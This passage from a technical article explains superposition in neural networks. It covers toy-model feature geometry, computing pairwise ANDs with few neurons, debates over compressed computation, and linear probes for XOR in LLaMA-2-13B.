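| Pre-activation without a bias | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
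| After the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| After the ReLU, with a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference, and the bias removes the remaining interference but shrinks the signal to 0.69. Longer weight vectors can compensate. Multiplying all the pre-activations by 1.45, including the bias, returns the output to 1, but only for a feature value of 1. A value of 0.5 gives an output of 0.28, and values below 0.31 give 0.

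A smaller bias is therefore a better compromise when feature values vary. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying the inner products by 1.2 and using a bias of −0.2 reduce the pentagon's error for a single active feature by about 70%. Elhage and colleagues found the same combination of a slight negative bias and longer weight vectors in their trained pentagons.

The outputs are less accurate when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 of the original pentagon are both 1, their outputs are only 0.19 each, while the output for feature 2, which is off, is 0.62. No bias can correct this, because feature 2 has the largest pre-activation of the three and all five directions are equivalent.

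Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an exact test of how many features can be active at once. They consider features that are 0 or 1 and require only that each output be positive when its feature is on and zero when it is off. Suppose that up to k features are active. When a feature is off, its bias must cancel the worst positive interference from k others. When the feature is on, its signal must outweigh both this bias and the worst negative interference from k − 1 others. Suitable biases exist exactly when, for every feature,

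(sum of the k largest positive inner products) + (sum of the sizes of the k − 1 most negative ones) < squared length of the feature's direction

For the pentagon, the left side is 0.31 when k = 1 and 0.62 + 0.81 = 1.43 when k = 2, so only one feature can be active at a time. The opposite pair also allows only one. The triangle allows two, because its left side is ½ when k = 2. It does not allow three, because three equal features add up to h = 0, which is the same as no active feature.

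Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate such collisions by using the triangle's directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (⅓, 0, 0) then has the same h as a salmon pink with values (1, ⅔, ⅔).

The test is strict because it requires every combination of active features to work. For 50 features in 25 dimensions with overlaps of equal size, it guarantees correct identification of only three active features at once, but in one example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the network correctly identifies six. They prove that, for well-spread directions, the guaranteed number grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. For random combinations, the number that almost always works grows nearly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

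### How sparsity and importance change the arrangement

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two opposite pairs, and the fifth was still not represented. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 features in 20, changed similarly as sparsity increased, with the less important features entering superposition first.

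They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much space each feature has to itself, they defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum includes wᵢ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. For a feature in a pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2·0.31² + 2·0.81² = 2.5, so its dimensionality is ⅖, and the five features together account for exactly two dimensions.

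| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism (a box with its top twisted) | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

The trained features clustered at these values instead of spreading evenly between them. Opposite pairs were common across a wide range of sparsities, probably in part because no arrangement can hold more than two features per dimension without positive interference.

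The shapes are distorted when some features are active more often than others. In a pentagon, a more frequent feature gets more room. If one feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network switches from a pentagon to two opposite pairs and no longer represents the rare feature. Gradient descent does not easily move a network between the two arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the best result.

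Superposition also made the networks easier to fool. Small changes to several features can add up in the output of another feature whose direction overlaps with theirs. The networks' vulnerability to changes chosen for this effect more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Replications and an explanation of the shapes

Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research independently reproduced the main results, so superposition in this toy model is well established, but its geometry is less general. Redwood's researchers found that the boundaries between the outcomes changed considerably with the activation function. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related model, with a quadratic activation function, in which features tend to form one large group instead of several small polygons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their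 model.

The shapes now have a good explanation within the toy model. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In nearly all of them, the dimensionalities of the features added up to almost the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible. They prove that if the total reaches this maximum exactly, the features must divide into groups at right angles to each other, and each group must cover its own space evenly. Mathematicians call such a group a tight frame, and all the shapes in the table are tight frames.

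The theorem does not determine which tight frame training will produce. For example, two pairs of perpendicular directions in a plane form a tight frame at any angle between the pairs. In the sparsest networks, the total fell slightly short of the maximum, and some features did not belong cleanly to a single group. Ivanov and colleagues checked the totals only in toy models.

The toy model remains useful for testing interpretability methods because its features are known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. In this model, those mechanisms should be the individual columns of W.

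In a real network, a neuron that responds to several features does not prove that there are more features than dimensions. If two perpendicular feature directions each line up with one neuron and we rotate both by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cites experiments in which random starting weights led several features to share a neuron even though there were enough neurons for each to have its own.

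### Features that occur together

So far, the features have been independent, but in real data many are correlated. Elhage and colleagues tested an extreme case in which certain features were always active together. The networks tended to put these features at right angles when there was room. With less room, they placed them side by side, and with even less, they merged them into a single direction. Features that were never active together usually ended up opposite each other, where their interference does no harm.

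In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used more realistic correlations. Their features were 10,000 common words, each marked as present or absent in a passage from Wikipedia. The network had to compress this list and restore it, as in the original toy model.

Interference often helped these networks restore their inputs. The direction for "December" overlapped positively with that for "Christmas", so when both words were in a passage, "December" helped to restore "Christmas". For "Beatles", the network restored almost nothing when the word was the only input, but R² was above 0.5 on ordinary passages. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the output for "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias kept that output low when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

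A linear decoder may be able to restore correlated features, because they vary mostly along a few shared directions. For the twelve months, which overlapped with one another, a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.98. The limit of ½ for the opposite pair therefore depends on its two features being independent. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could restore the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

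The number of dimensions and weight decay both affect which arrangement training produces. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on twelve features correlated like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle, as they would in a linear network. With six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve each feature had its own dimension. Weight decay favours the linear arrangement because it has smaller weights. Its squared weights sum to about the number of dimensions, compared with about the number of features when each direction has length 1.

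The word network also arranged the months in a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. In modular addition, no pair of numbers appears more often than any other, so the circles must have a different origin. They come from the sines and cosines the network uses in its calculation, and they can appear even without superposition.

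## Computing the AND of every pair with few neurons

The networks in the previous section only store features and recover them. A useful layer must also compute new features, and it may be able to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition.

Hänni and colleagues study this problem through a task they call Universal AND. The input is a list of m binary features, at most s of which are 1. The network has a single layer of d ReLU neurons. For each pair of features, some weighted sum of the activations must stay within a small error ε of the pair's AND on every allowed input. Using one neuron per pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for 100 features. A network with fewer neurons can still succeed because the answers may be approximate.

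### Sharing neurons between pairs

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1. Its pre-activation is the number of inputs in its subset that are on, minus 1, so the neuron is active when at least two of those inputs are on. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both inputs.

Eight inputs and 14 neurons are enough for a small example. Each neuron adds up four inputs, and we choose the subsets by hand so that every pair of inputs shares three neurons and every three inputs share one. There are 28 pairs, twice as many as neurons. Suppose that inputs 1 and 2 share the neurons with subsets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 7, 8}:

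| Active inputs | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 5, 6} | {1, 2, 7, 8} | Average | Correct AND of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1⅓ | 1 |
| 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ⅔ | 0 |

The extra input 3 raises one of the three activations by 1, which adds ⅓ to the average. With at most two active inputs, no readout is wrong by more than ⅓, so a threshold of ½ gives the right answer for all 28 pairs. With three active inputs, the threshold can fail, as in the last row.

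The error from one extra input is the fraction of the pair's neurons that also include it. A wider layer can make this fraction smaller. If 1,000 neurons each include any given input with probability 0.2, a pair shares about 40 neurons, and about 8 of them include any particular third input, so the error is about 0.2. With 100,000 neurons and a probability of 0.02, a pair still shares about 40 neurons, but on average fewer than one includes the third input, so the error falls to about 0.02.

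### How the width grows

Hänni and colleagues set the probability to (log m)²/√d. Each pair then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons at any width, so it is very unlikely that any pair shares none. If neither member of the pair is on, a neuron causes an error only when it contains two other active inputs, and the total error is at most about s³(log m)⁴/d. If one or both members are on, a single other active input can cause an error, and the total is at most about s²(log m)²/√d. The second bound is larger in wide layers. For a fixed s, a width of about (log m)⁸/ε² keeps every error below ε.

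The number of neurons therefore grows only as a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows as m². But that power is the eighth, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. If we ignore the unknown constant in the bound and ask for an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times the number of pairs. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a saving at realistic sizes.

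The bound also assumes that each input arrives separately. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer has to recover them first. It can do this by multiplying its first weight matrix by a matrix of feature readouts. Each recovered input contains a little interference, and a neuron that adds up many inputs also adds up their interference. The width then has to grow roughly as √m/ε², again with powers of log m.

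The paper's abstract gives a larger figure for this case, m^(2/3), which matches its theorem about deep networks. In a deep network, each layer's errors feed into the next and could grow quickly, so Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with error-correction layers, which bring the feature values closer to 0 or 1. A network that imitates a deep logical circuit with m gates per layer then needs about m^(2/3)·s² neurons per layer.

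### Why a dividing line is not enough

Requiring a readout to be within ε of 0 or 1 is stronger than requiring linear separability, and it allows later layers to compute with the readouts. If two readouts are each within ε of their features, applying the one-neuron AND to them gives an answer within 2ε of the correct one. Linear separability alone does not guarantee this bound.

Let the inputs be all points (x1, x2) with coordinates between −1 and 1, and let the two features be "x1 is positive" and "x2 is positive". For each feature, a straight line separates the inputs where it is true from those where it is false. Their AND is true at (0.001, 1) and false at (−0.001, 1), so an accurate readout would have to rise by almost 1 over a distance of 0.002. Closer points require a steeper rise. Every network has a maximum slope, so no layer can keep the error below a fixed ε smaller than ½ for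 all of these inputs.

Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that no layer makes this AND even linearly separable. Their example does not support it, because four neurons are enough:

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) = 2·min(x1, x2)

The smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are positive, so a threshold at zero computes the AND.

The claim becomes true if we change the first feature to "x1 is at least 0" and leave the second alone. The AND is then true at (0, ½) but false just to the left of it. It is false at (½, 0) but true just above it. Because the readout is continuous, a threshold that classified all the neighbouring points correctly would have to equal the readout at both (0, ½) and (½, 0). The readout would then be the same at both points, but the AND is true at one and false at the other, so no threshold can separate them. This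 is a borderline case, and the lack of a fixed gap matters more for real networks.

### Random weights also work

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases makes every pairwise AND readable, without specially constructed subsets. For separate inputs, a width of about 1/ε² times powers of log m is enough. To read the AND of a given pair, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs.

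With standard normal weights and no other active inputs, the average activations are:

| Active inputs of the pair | Neurons with same signs | Neurons with opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The readout compares the average activation of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign with that of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When only one input is on, the sign of the other input's weight makes no difference, so the two averages are equal. When both are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the first average is higher. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons.

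A linear probe can therefore find the AND of two features in a layer that never learned to compute it, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses the AND.

### What training finds

None of these proofs involves training. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the Universal AND task, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and exactly three active inputs per example. A trained linear readout gave an output for each pair. Most pairs have both inputs off, so Newgas weighted the root-mean-square error to give equal influence to three groups of pairs, those with zero, one and two active inputs. Training also included weight decay.

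In the resulting networks, every neuron had a substantial weight for every input. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. There was no visible pattern in which inputs got which value.

For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore come in four types. Type A has the weight 0.1 for both inputs, and type C has −0.25 for both. Type B1 has 0.1 for the first and −0.25 for the second, and type B2 has the reverse. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

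| Neuron type | Neither input on | Only x1 on | Only x2 on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4·(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last row is the AND, and it closely matches the trained readout. It follows the same rule as the readout for random weights, adding neurons with matching signs and subtracting the others. If only x1 is on, types A and B1 cancel because they have the same weight for x1 and therefore the same activation. Types B2 and C cancel for the same reason.

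If both inputs are on, the four pre-activations are 0.25, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.45, and the same combination gives 0. The ReLU sets the three negative values to 0 and keeps the 0.25, so the AND comes entirely from the ReLU's nonlinearity.

A third active input shifts each neuron's pre-activation by 0.1 or −0.25. With the typical weights, the readout then averages 1.05 instead of 1 for a pair with both inputs active, and still averages 0 for all other pairs. Individual readouts vary around these averages because each pair has its own random selection of neurons. With 1,000 neurons, this variation should be about 0.03 for a pair with both inputs active, 0.06 for a pair with one and 0.12 for a pair with none. It is largest for pairs with none because only about 6% of the neurons are of type C for a given pair, so each needs a large readout weight.

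The loss rose as Newgas reduced the number of neurons, but nearly every width produced the same kind of circuit. Even with as many neurons as pairs, training did not assign one neuron to each pair. With ten or more active inputs, training began to find worse solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions outputs 0.4·(x1 + x2), which has no term for the interaction between the inputs.

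The two-valued weights mattered less than the dense connections. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern and the loss was worse by only a constant factor.

Newgas suggests that dense weights do better because each readout can average over every neuron. Each neuron is noisier than in the sparse construction, but the readout averages over many more of them. By an approximate calculation, the variance of the readout is proportional to s²/d for the dense circuit and to s/(√d·(log m)²) for the sparse one, so the dense circuit is better in wide layers with few active inputs. This comparison is of little use at the size of the experiment, though, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons the formula for the connection probability gives 0.67 (with natural logarithms), so the "sparse" construction would not be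 sparse either. Weight decay is a simpler explanation for the dense weights, since it favours spreading a calculation over many small weights.

The same neurons can also be used to compute other functions of the pair. Exclusive-or, for example, is (20/3)·(B1 + B2) − (40/3)·C. It requires larger readout weights than AND does, so it would be harder to learn with weight decay.

### An apparent success and an objection

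Researchers have disagreed about a simpler task, in which each output depends on only one input. In this task too, a network with fewer neurons than outputs must either share neurons between outputs or omit some outputs.

The earliest example is from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature in a sparse list. The networks had fewer neurons than features, so features shared neurons and interfered with each other's outputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how the networks limited this interference. If an active feature adds 0.5 to an unrelated output, a second neuron can subtract 0.8, and a final ReLU then sets the resulting −0.3 to 0. This final ReLU weakens the example of computing with few neurons, because each output has its own ReLU and the whole network therefore has more nonlinear units than features.

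Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, removed the ReLUs at the output. Their network has 50 hidden neurons and takes 100 sparse features as input, with values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps each feature to a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and add their results to it, a design called a residual connection. The transpose of the random matrix then maps the total back to 100 outputs. The target for each feature x is x + ReLU(x), and the residual connection is meant to supply the x term.

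If the functions don't share neurons, the best simple strategy is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the rest. The average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6, so the average squared error for an active feature is half that, or about 0.083. The trained network did better on sparse inputs, apparently by computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its designers called this "compressed computation" because they suspected it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

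Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the residual connection does not return x. It returns (I − M)x, where I is the identity matrix and M contains many small numbers, typically about 0.03 in size. To reach the target, the neurons have to produce

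ReLU(x) + Mx

The second term, an unintended result of the design, mixes the features. A network can lower its loss by fitting this term without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained the neurons directly on this target, so that they could vary M. With M = 0, the network did no better than the simple strategy on sparse inputs. The loss fell as M's entries grew, until they reached a typical size of about 0.03. The neurons' input and output weights lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M has its largest eigenvalues. When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued its training with M = 0, its loss immediately returned to that of the simple strategy. This suggests that the mixing doesn't merely help training find a good solution that would work without it.

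This is convincing evidence that the advantage came from the mixing term, even though the curves show single training runs. It doesn't fully explain the network, because a set of weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone also beat the simple strategy but did not match the trained network.

### A different loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) eliminated the mixing term by removing the residual connection. They confirmed that training on squared error then produces the simple strategy, in which the network learns half of the features and ignores the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 features about equally well.

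The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. Suppose a network can either handle one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, so ignoring one feature is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so handling both features imperfectly is better.

Every exponent tried between 2.5 and 8 spread the error evenly across features, so 4 is not special. The standard deviation across features was at most 5% of the mean, compared with almost 100% for squared error. The simple strategy's fourth-power loss was 28 times that of the trained network.

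The trained network gives each feature a codeword, a group of five to seven neurons (out of 50) that respond to it. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's weights to the neurons in its codeword are about 0.34, and its other weights are about −0.02. When the feature is positive, it activates its codeword. When it is negative, these neurons stay off and the rest receive only tiny positive signals, so the output is close to 0, as the task requires.

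Errors occur when two active features share a neuron. If one feature is 0.8 and the other −0.6, the shared neuron's pre-activation is about 0.07 instead of 0.27. The first feature's other neurons are unaffected, so its output is only somewhat too low. The network also shrinks all its outputs, which reduces the interference in the outputs of inactive features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that outputs are about 0.81 times the correct value on average.

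To test the codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced in its own codeword and moved them to the codeword of another. For every pair of features with codewords of the same length, the second feature then had the largest output. They also replaced all the weights with a simplified version with only three adjustable numbers: one weight inside the codewords, one outside, and a scale for the readout. The readout was the pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. The loss of this version was only 1.13 times that of the trained network.

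The particular codewords hardly matter as long as their overlaps are small. Hand-designed codewords with five neurons each and small overlaps gave 1.12 times the original loss, while random codewords with uncontrolled overlaps gave 1.90 times. The remaining difference comes from variations in the individual weights and the readout. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for part of the variation, but the rest is unexplained.

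The later result is consistent with the objection because the 2025 network owed its advantage to the mixing term, and the network trained on the fourth power has no such term. Tests of its codewords also show directly how the features share neurons. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.

Squared error doesn't always prevent sharing, either. Newgas's networks were trained with a form of it and still shared every neuron, even without a residual connection to add a mixing term. But the tasks differ, and Newgas also gave extra weight to the rare cases where an AND is true. So the choice between sharing and ignoring depends on both the task and the loss.

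Having fewer neurons than functions is also not enough to show superposition. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a network that was trained to recognise pairs of names and relied partly on superposition and partly on another method. In its pure form, the other method needs, in principle, only two neurons for any number of pairs, because all the names can be placed on a single number line. If both names in each pair have the same number and different pairs have different numbers, the absolute value of the difference between two names' numbers is zero only when the names belong together.

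### How far neurons can share

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on sharing by counting possible tasks. Suppose one network design can compute any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, given suitable parameters. Each of the m′! possible orders needs different parameters, because if two orders had the same parameters, the network would give the same outputs for both, and at least one set of outputs would be wrong. For almost all orders, the parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′·log₂ m′.

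For the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, this is about 53,600 bits. If the parameters form one square matrix with 8 bits per entry, the matrix needs at least 6,700 entries, so the layer needs at least 82 neurons. In general, with a fixed number of layers and bits per parameter, the width must grow at least as fast as √(m′·log m′). This bound still holds, with a smaller constant, if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction (below half) of a suitable set of test inputs. It also holds for any activation function, because the proof does not depend on how the network computes its outputs.

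If only a few features are active at a time, n neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n, but by this argument they can compute at most about n²/log n. Adler and Shavit present this bound as a limit on how far one can shrink a model without reducing the range of functions it can express. The bound doesn't apply to any single function, because that function may have a much shorter description than most.

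The bound therefore doesn't conflict with the narrower layers of Hänni and colleagues. 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs, whose square root is about 7,000, while √m is only 100. But Hänni and colleagues always compute the same complete set of ANDs. The readout weights, which they do not count, handle any choice of order. Adler and Shavit count all the parameters and also require the outputs to be in superposition, so that the next layer can use them directly.

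They also give a construction that nearly reaches their limit, with a width of about √m′·log m′. It is exact when at most two inputs are active, and it can be repeated over many layers without accumulating errors. Its width grows exponentially with the number of active inputs allowed.

When each input affects only a few outputs, the construction uses feature channel coding, which assigns each output a group of neurons called its channel. The network sends both inputs of an AND to every neuron in its channel, and each of these neurons computes the AND. Suppose the AND of x1 and x2 has the channel {3, 7, 9}, and the AND of x1 and x3 has the channel {2, 7, 8}. If x1 and x2 are on, neurons 3, 7 and 9 are active, so the average over the first channel is 1. The average over the second is ⅓, because the channels share only neuron 7.

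Unlike the random subsets, the channels are chosen according to the outputs. A network that has to compute only some of the ANDs can reserve neurons for those pairs and none for the rest.

Training can produce such codes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that later work by Adler and others used the signs of the weights to find output channels in two-layer networks trained on sparse lists of ANDs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim provide another example with their codewords, and cite a third, in which a network learned binary codes while being trained to identify which of its inputs were active. These networks are all small, and the researchers knew in advance which features to look for.

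Newgas's networks are the exception, because every neuron contributed to every output. They had to compute all the pairs, so each input affected 99 outputs. Separate channels help less with that much overlap, which may be why training found a dense solution.

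## Pairs of features inside language models

In the networks discussed so far, the researchers knew which features to look for, but in a large language model we don't know them in advance. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. At every token, each layer adds its results to a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. We can therefore record an activation vector for every token and look for features in it.

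We can still test the pictures of pairs on such a model by choosing two features ourselves. Researchers have done this for the exclusive-or of two unrelated features, which a model has no obvious reason to compute. They have also studied how a model computes whether the next word fits on the current line, a comparison it often has to make.

### Four points and sixteen functions

Two yes/no features, a and b, have four combinations. A yes/no function labels each combination true or false, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. If each combination has its own point in a plane and no three points lie on one line, a linear readout with a threshold can compute exactly 14 of the 16, wherever the points are.

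Four such points form either a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross or a triangle with the fourth point inside. No line can separate the ends of one diagonal of the quadrilateral from the ends of the other, or the inner point of the triangle from its three corners. A line can make every other split. The impossible split in each case rules out two functions, because either group could be the true one.

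| Arrangement | Functions lost |
|---|---|
| Square with a on one axis and b on the other | XOR and its negation |
| The same square, with (false, true) and (true, true) swapped | a and its negation |
| Triangle with (true, true) inside | AND and its negation |

Moving the points around in the plane can therefore make XOR readable, but only by giving up something else.

A third dimension removes the limit. If true is 1, false is 0, and the coordinates are a, b and their XOR, the four points are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). These are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any corner from the other three. For example, AND equals (a + b − XOR)/2. Any other third coordinate also works if it moves the four points out of a common plane by more than the noise.

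### Looking for XOR in LLaMA

A researcher at Google DeepMind suggested that when a language model represents two features linearly, it often represents their XOR linearly too, even if it has no apparent use for the XOR. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought this was absurd, and in January 2024 he set out to disprove it with experiments.

He used LLaMA-2-13B and short statements about the locations of cities. Some were true and some false, and half contained the word "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the others. For each statement, he took the 5,120-entry activation vector at the final full stop in layer 14. He then trained linear classifiers, called linear probes, on the vectors from 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

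The probe for the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" was almost perfectly accurate. A probe that detected only OR would have reached 75%.

Marks also subtracted the average vector of the negated statements from each negated statement, and the average vector of the other statements from each of those. After that, no linear probe could detect "not" accurately, but probes for XORs involving "not" still worked. In the tetrahedron, this subtraction removes the b coordinate and leaves the XOR coordinate unchanged.

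His other prompts were even more arbitrary. Each consisted of random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". Here too, a probe could read the XOR of the two final words. In every case he tried, accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect, and he concluded that he had been wrong.

Other people's results were less clear. In a similar experiment on a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews, probes reached more than 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, a probe exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at 16,000 steps of training. So readable XORs are common enough to worry about, but they don't appear for every pair in every model.

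### Why this was surprising

Marks expected the opposite, partly because linear probes often work on data unlike their training data, which they shouldn't do if every XOR is as prominent as the features themselves.

Suppose a model represents a, b and their XOR along three perpendicular directions, each with the value 1 or −1. We train a probe to detect a on examples where b is always false. XOR equals a in these examples, so the probe gives equal weight to the directions for a and XOR. When b is true, XOR is the opposite of a, so the two contributions cancel and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. The feature b could be anything that was constant in the training data, such as whether the text is a film review.

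The cancellation is much smaller when the XOR direction is weaker. If its values are r and −r, the probe with the widest margin has weights in the ratio 1 to r. The part of its score that depends on a is then proportional to 1 + r² when b is false and 1 − r² when b is true. Changing b from false to true therefore shrinks this part by 40% for r = ½, but by only 8% for r = 0.2.

Marks's data partly fit this explanation. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation in the activations, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards. A truth probe he trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one he trained on statements without "not" worked less well on negated statements.

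His other reason was that there are too many XORs for a model to represent them all. With n features, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 XORs of two or more features, which is over a million for 20 features. If every combination of the features can occur, a theorem by Forster implies that a linear readout of all the XORs needs about 2 to the power n/2 dimensions. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B would be enough for at most 24 features. There are far fewer XORs of pairs, only 190 for 20 features, so a model could represent many of those without representing the rest.

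### Useful or accidental?

Models may represent the XOR of two features because it is useful. With XOR as a third dimension, later layers can read all 16 functions of the two features, and early layers may compute many combinations before it is clear which ones will matter. XOR with "not" is a natural candidate because "not" reverses whether a statement is true, but the XOR of "true" and "banana" has no obvious use.

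The other explanation is that XOR appears by accident when neurons respond to both features. For example, take a neuron with the activation

h = ReLU(½·a + ½·b − 0.4)

The neuron's output h is 0 if neither feature is on, 0.1 if one is on and 0.6 if both are. The second feature to come on adds more than the first, so the four points no longer lie in a plane. If a and b are also available, then 1.5·(a + b) − 5·h is exactly their XOR, although the neuron may exist for an unrelated reason. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, can have a similar effect. If one head carries information about both features, each may reduce how much the head can carry about the other.

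Marks gave most weight to a version of the accidental explanation that depends on useful features. For instance, a model might represent "is Michael Jordan", which is an AND of a first name and a surname. The AND of two unrelated features has no such obvious use, but many useful features might each correlate slightly with it, and a probe could add up their signals. He still found it surprising that this could give nearly perfect accuracy.

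He tested whether training matters by shuffling LLaMA's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the sizes of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. This is evidence against pure chance, but it isn't decisive, because the dataset had only about 3,000 statements, fewer than the number of dimensions, and the training and test sets were not fully independent. In another informal experiment, random ReLU networks produced readable XORs, provided the input contained redundant copies of the features. Hänni and colleagues' proof about random layers also shows that training isn't always necessary.

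People who discussed the result proposed further tests. One was to remove the neurons that matter most for a feature and check whether the XOR can still be read. Another was to look at earlier layers, where XOR should be harder to read if it is a by-product of building general-purpose representations. A third was to train a small network with known features on a task that does not require XOR, then probe for XOR.

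The 2025 experiments by Newgas come close to that third test. The networks learned only the ANDs of pairs, but the same shared neurons also made XOR readable. Newgas offers this as an explanation of Marks's result, and it also suggests why probes can still generalise. In terms of the four neuron types from the previous section, the readouts are:

| Function | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
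| x1 | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 |
| XOR of x1 and x2 | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 |

The squared weights for XOR sum to nearly six times those for x1. The gap is larger still for individual neurons, because XOR relies most on type C, the rarest type. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore favour the plain feature.

We can use the typical weights that Newgas found to check how well such a probe generalises. Suppose we train a probe with x2 always off, using the smallest weights that make it output 0 when x1 is off and 1 when x1 is on. With x2 on, the outputs become about 0.48 and 1.35. Turning x1 on still raises the output by 0.87, so the probe has found a good direction. But when x1 is off, the output is now just below a threshold of ½, and a little noise would push it over. In this example, the main danger is that the outputs shift relative to the threshold, not that they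 cancel completely, as Marks feared.

This makes it plausible that XORs become readable by accident, but a network trained on lists of ANDs is very different from LLaMA. Nobody seems to have traced which neurons or attention heads make the XOR of "Alice" and "not" readable in LLaMA. Some XORs may well be useful and others accidental.

### What a successful probe means

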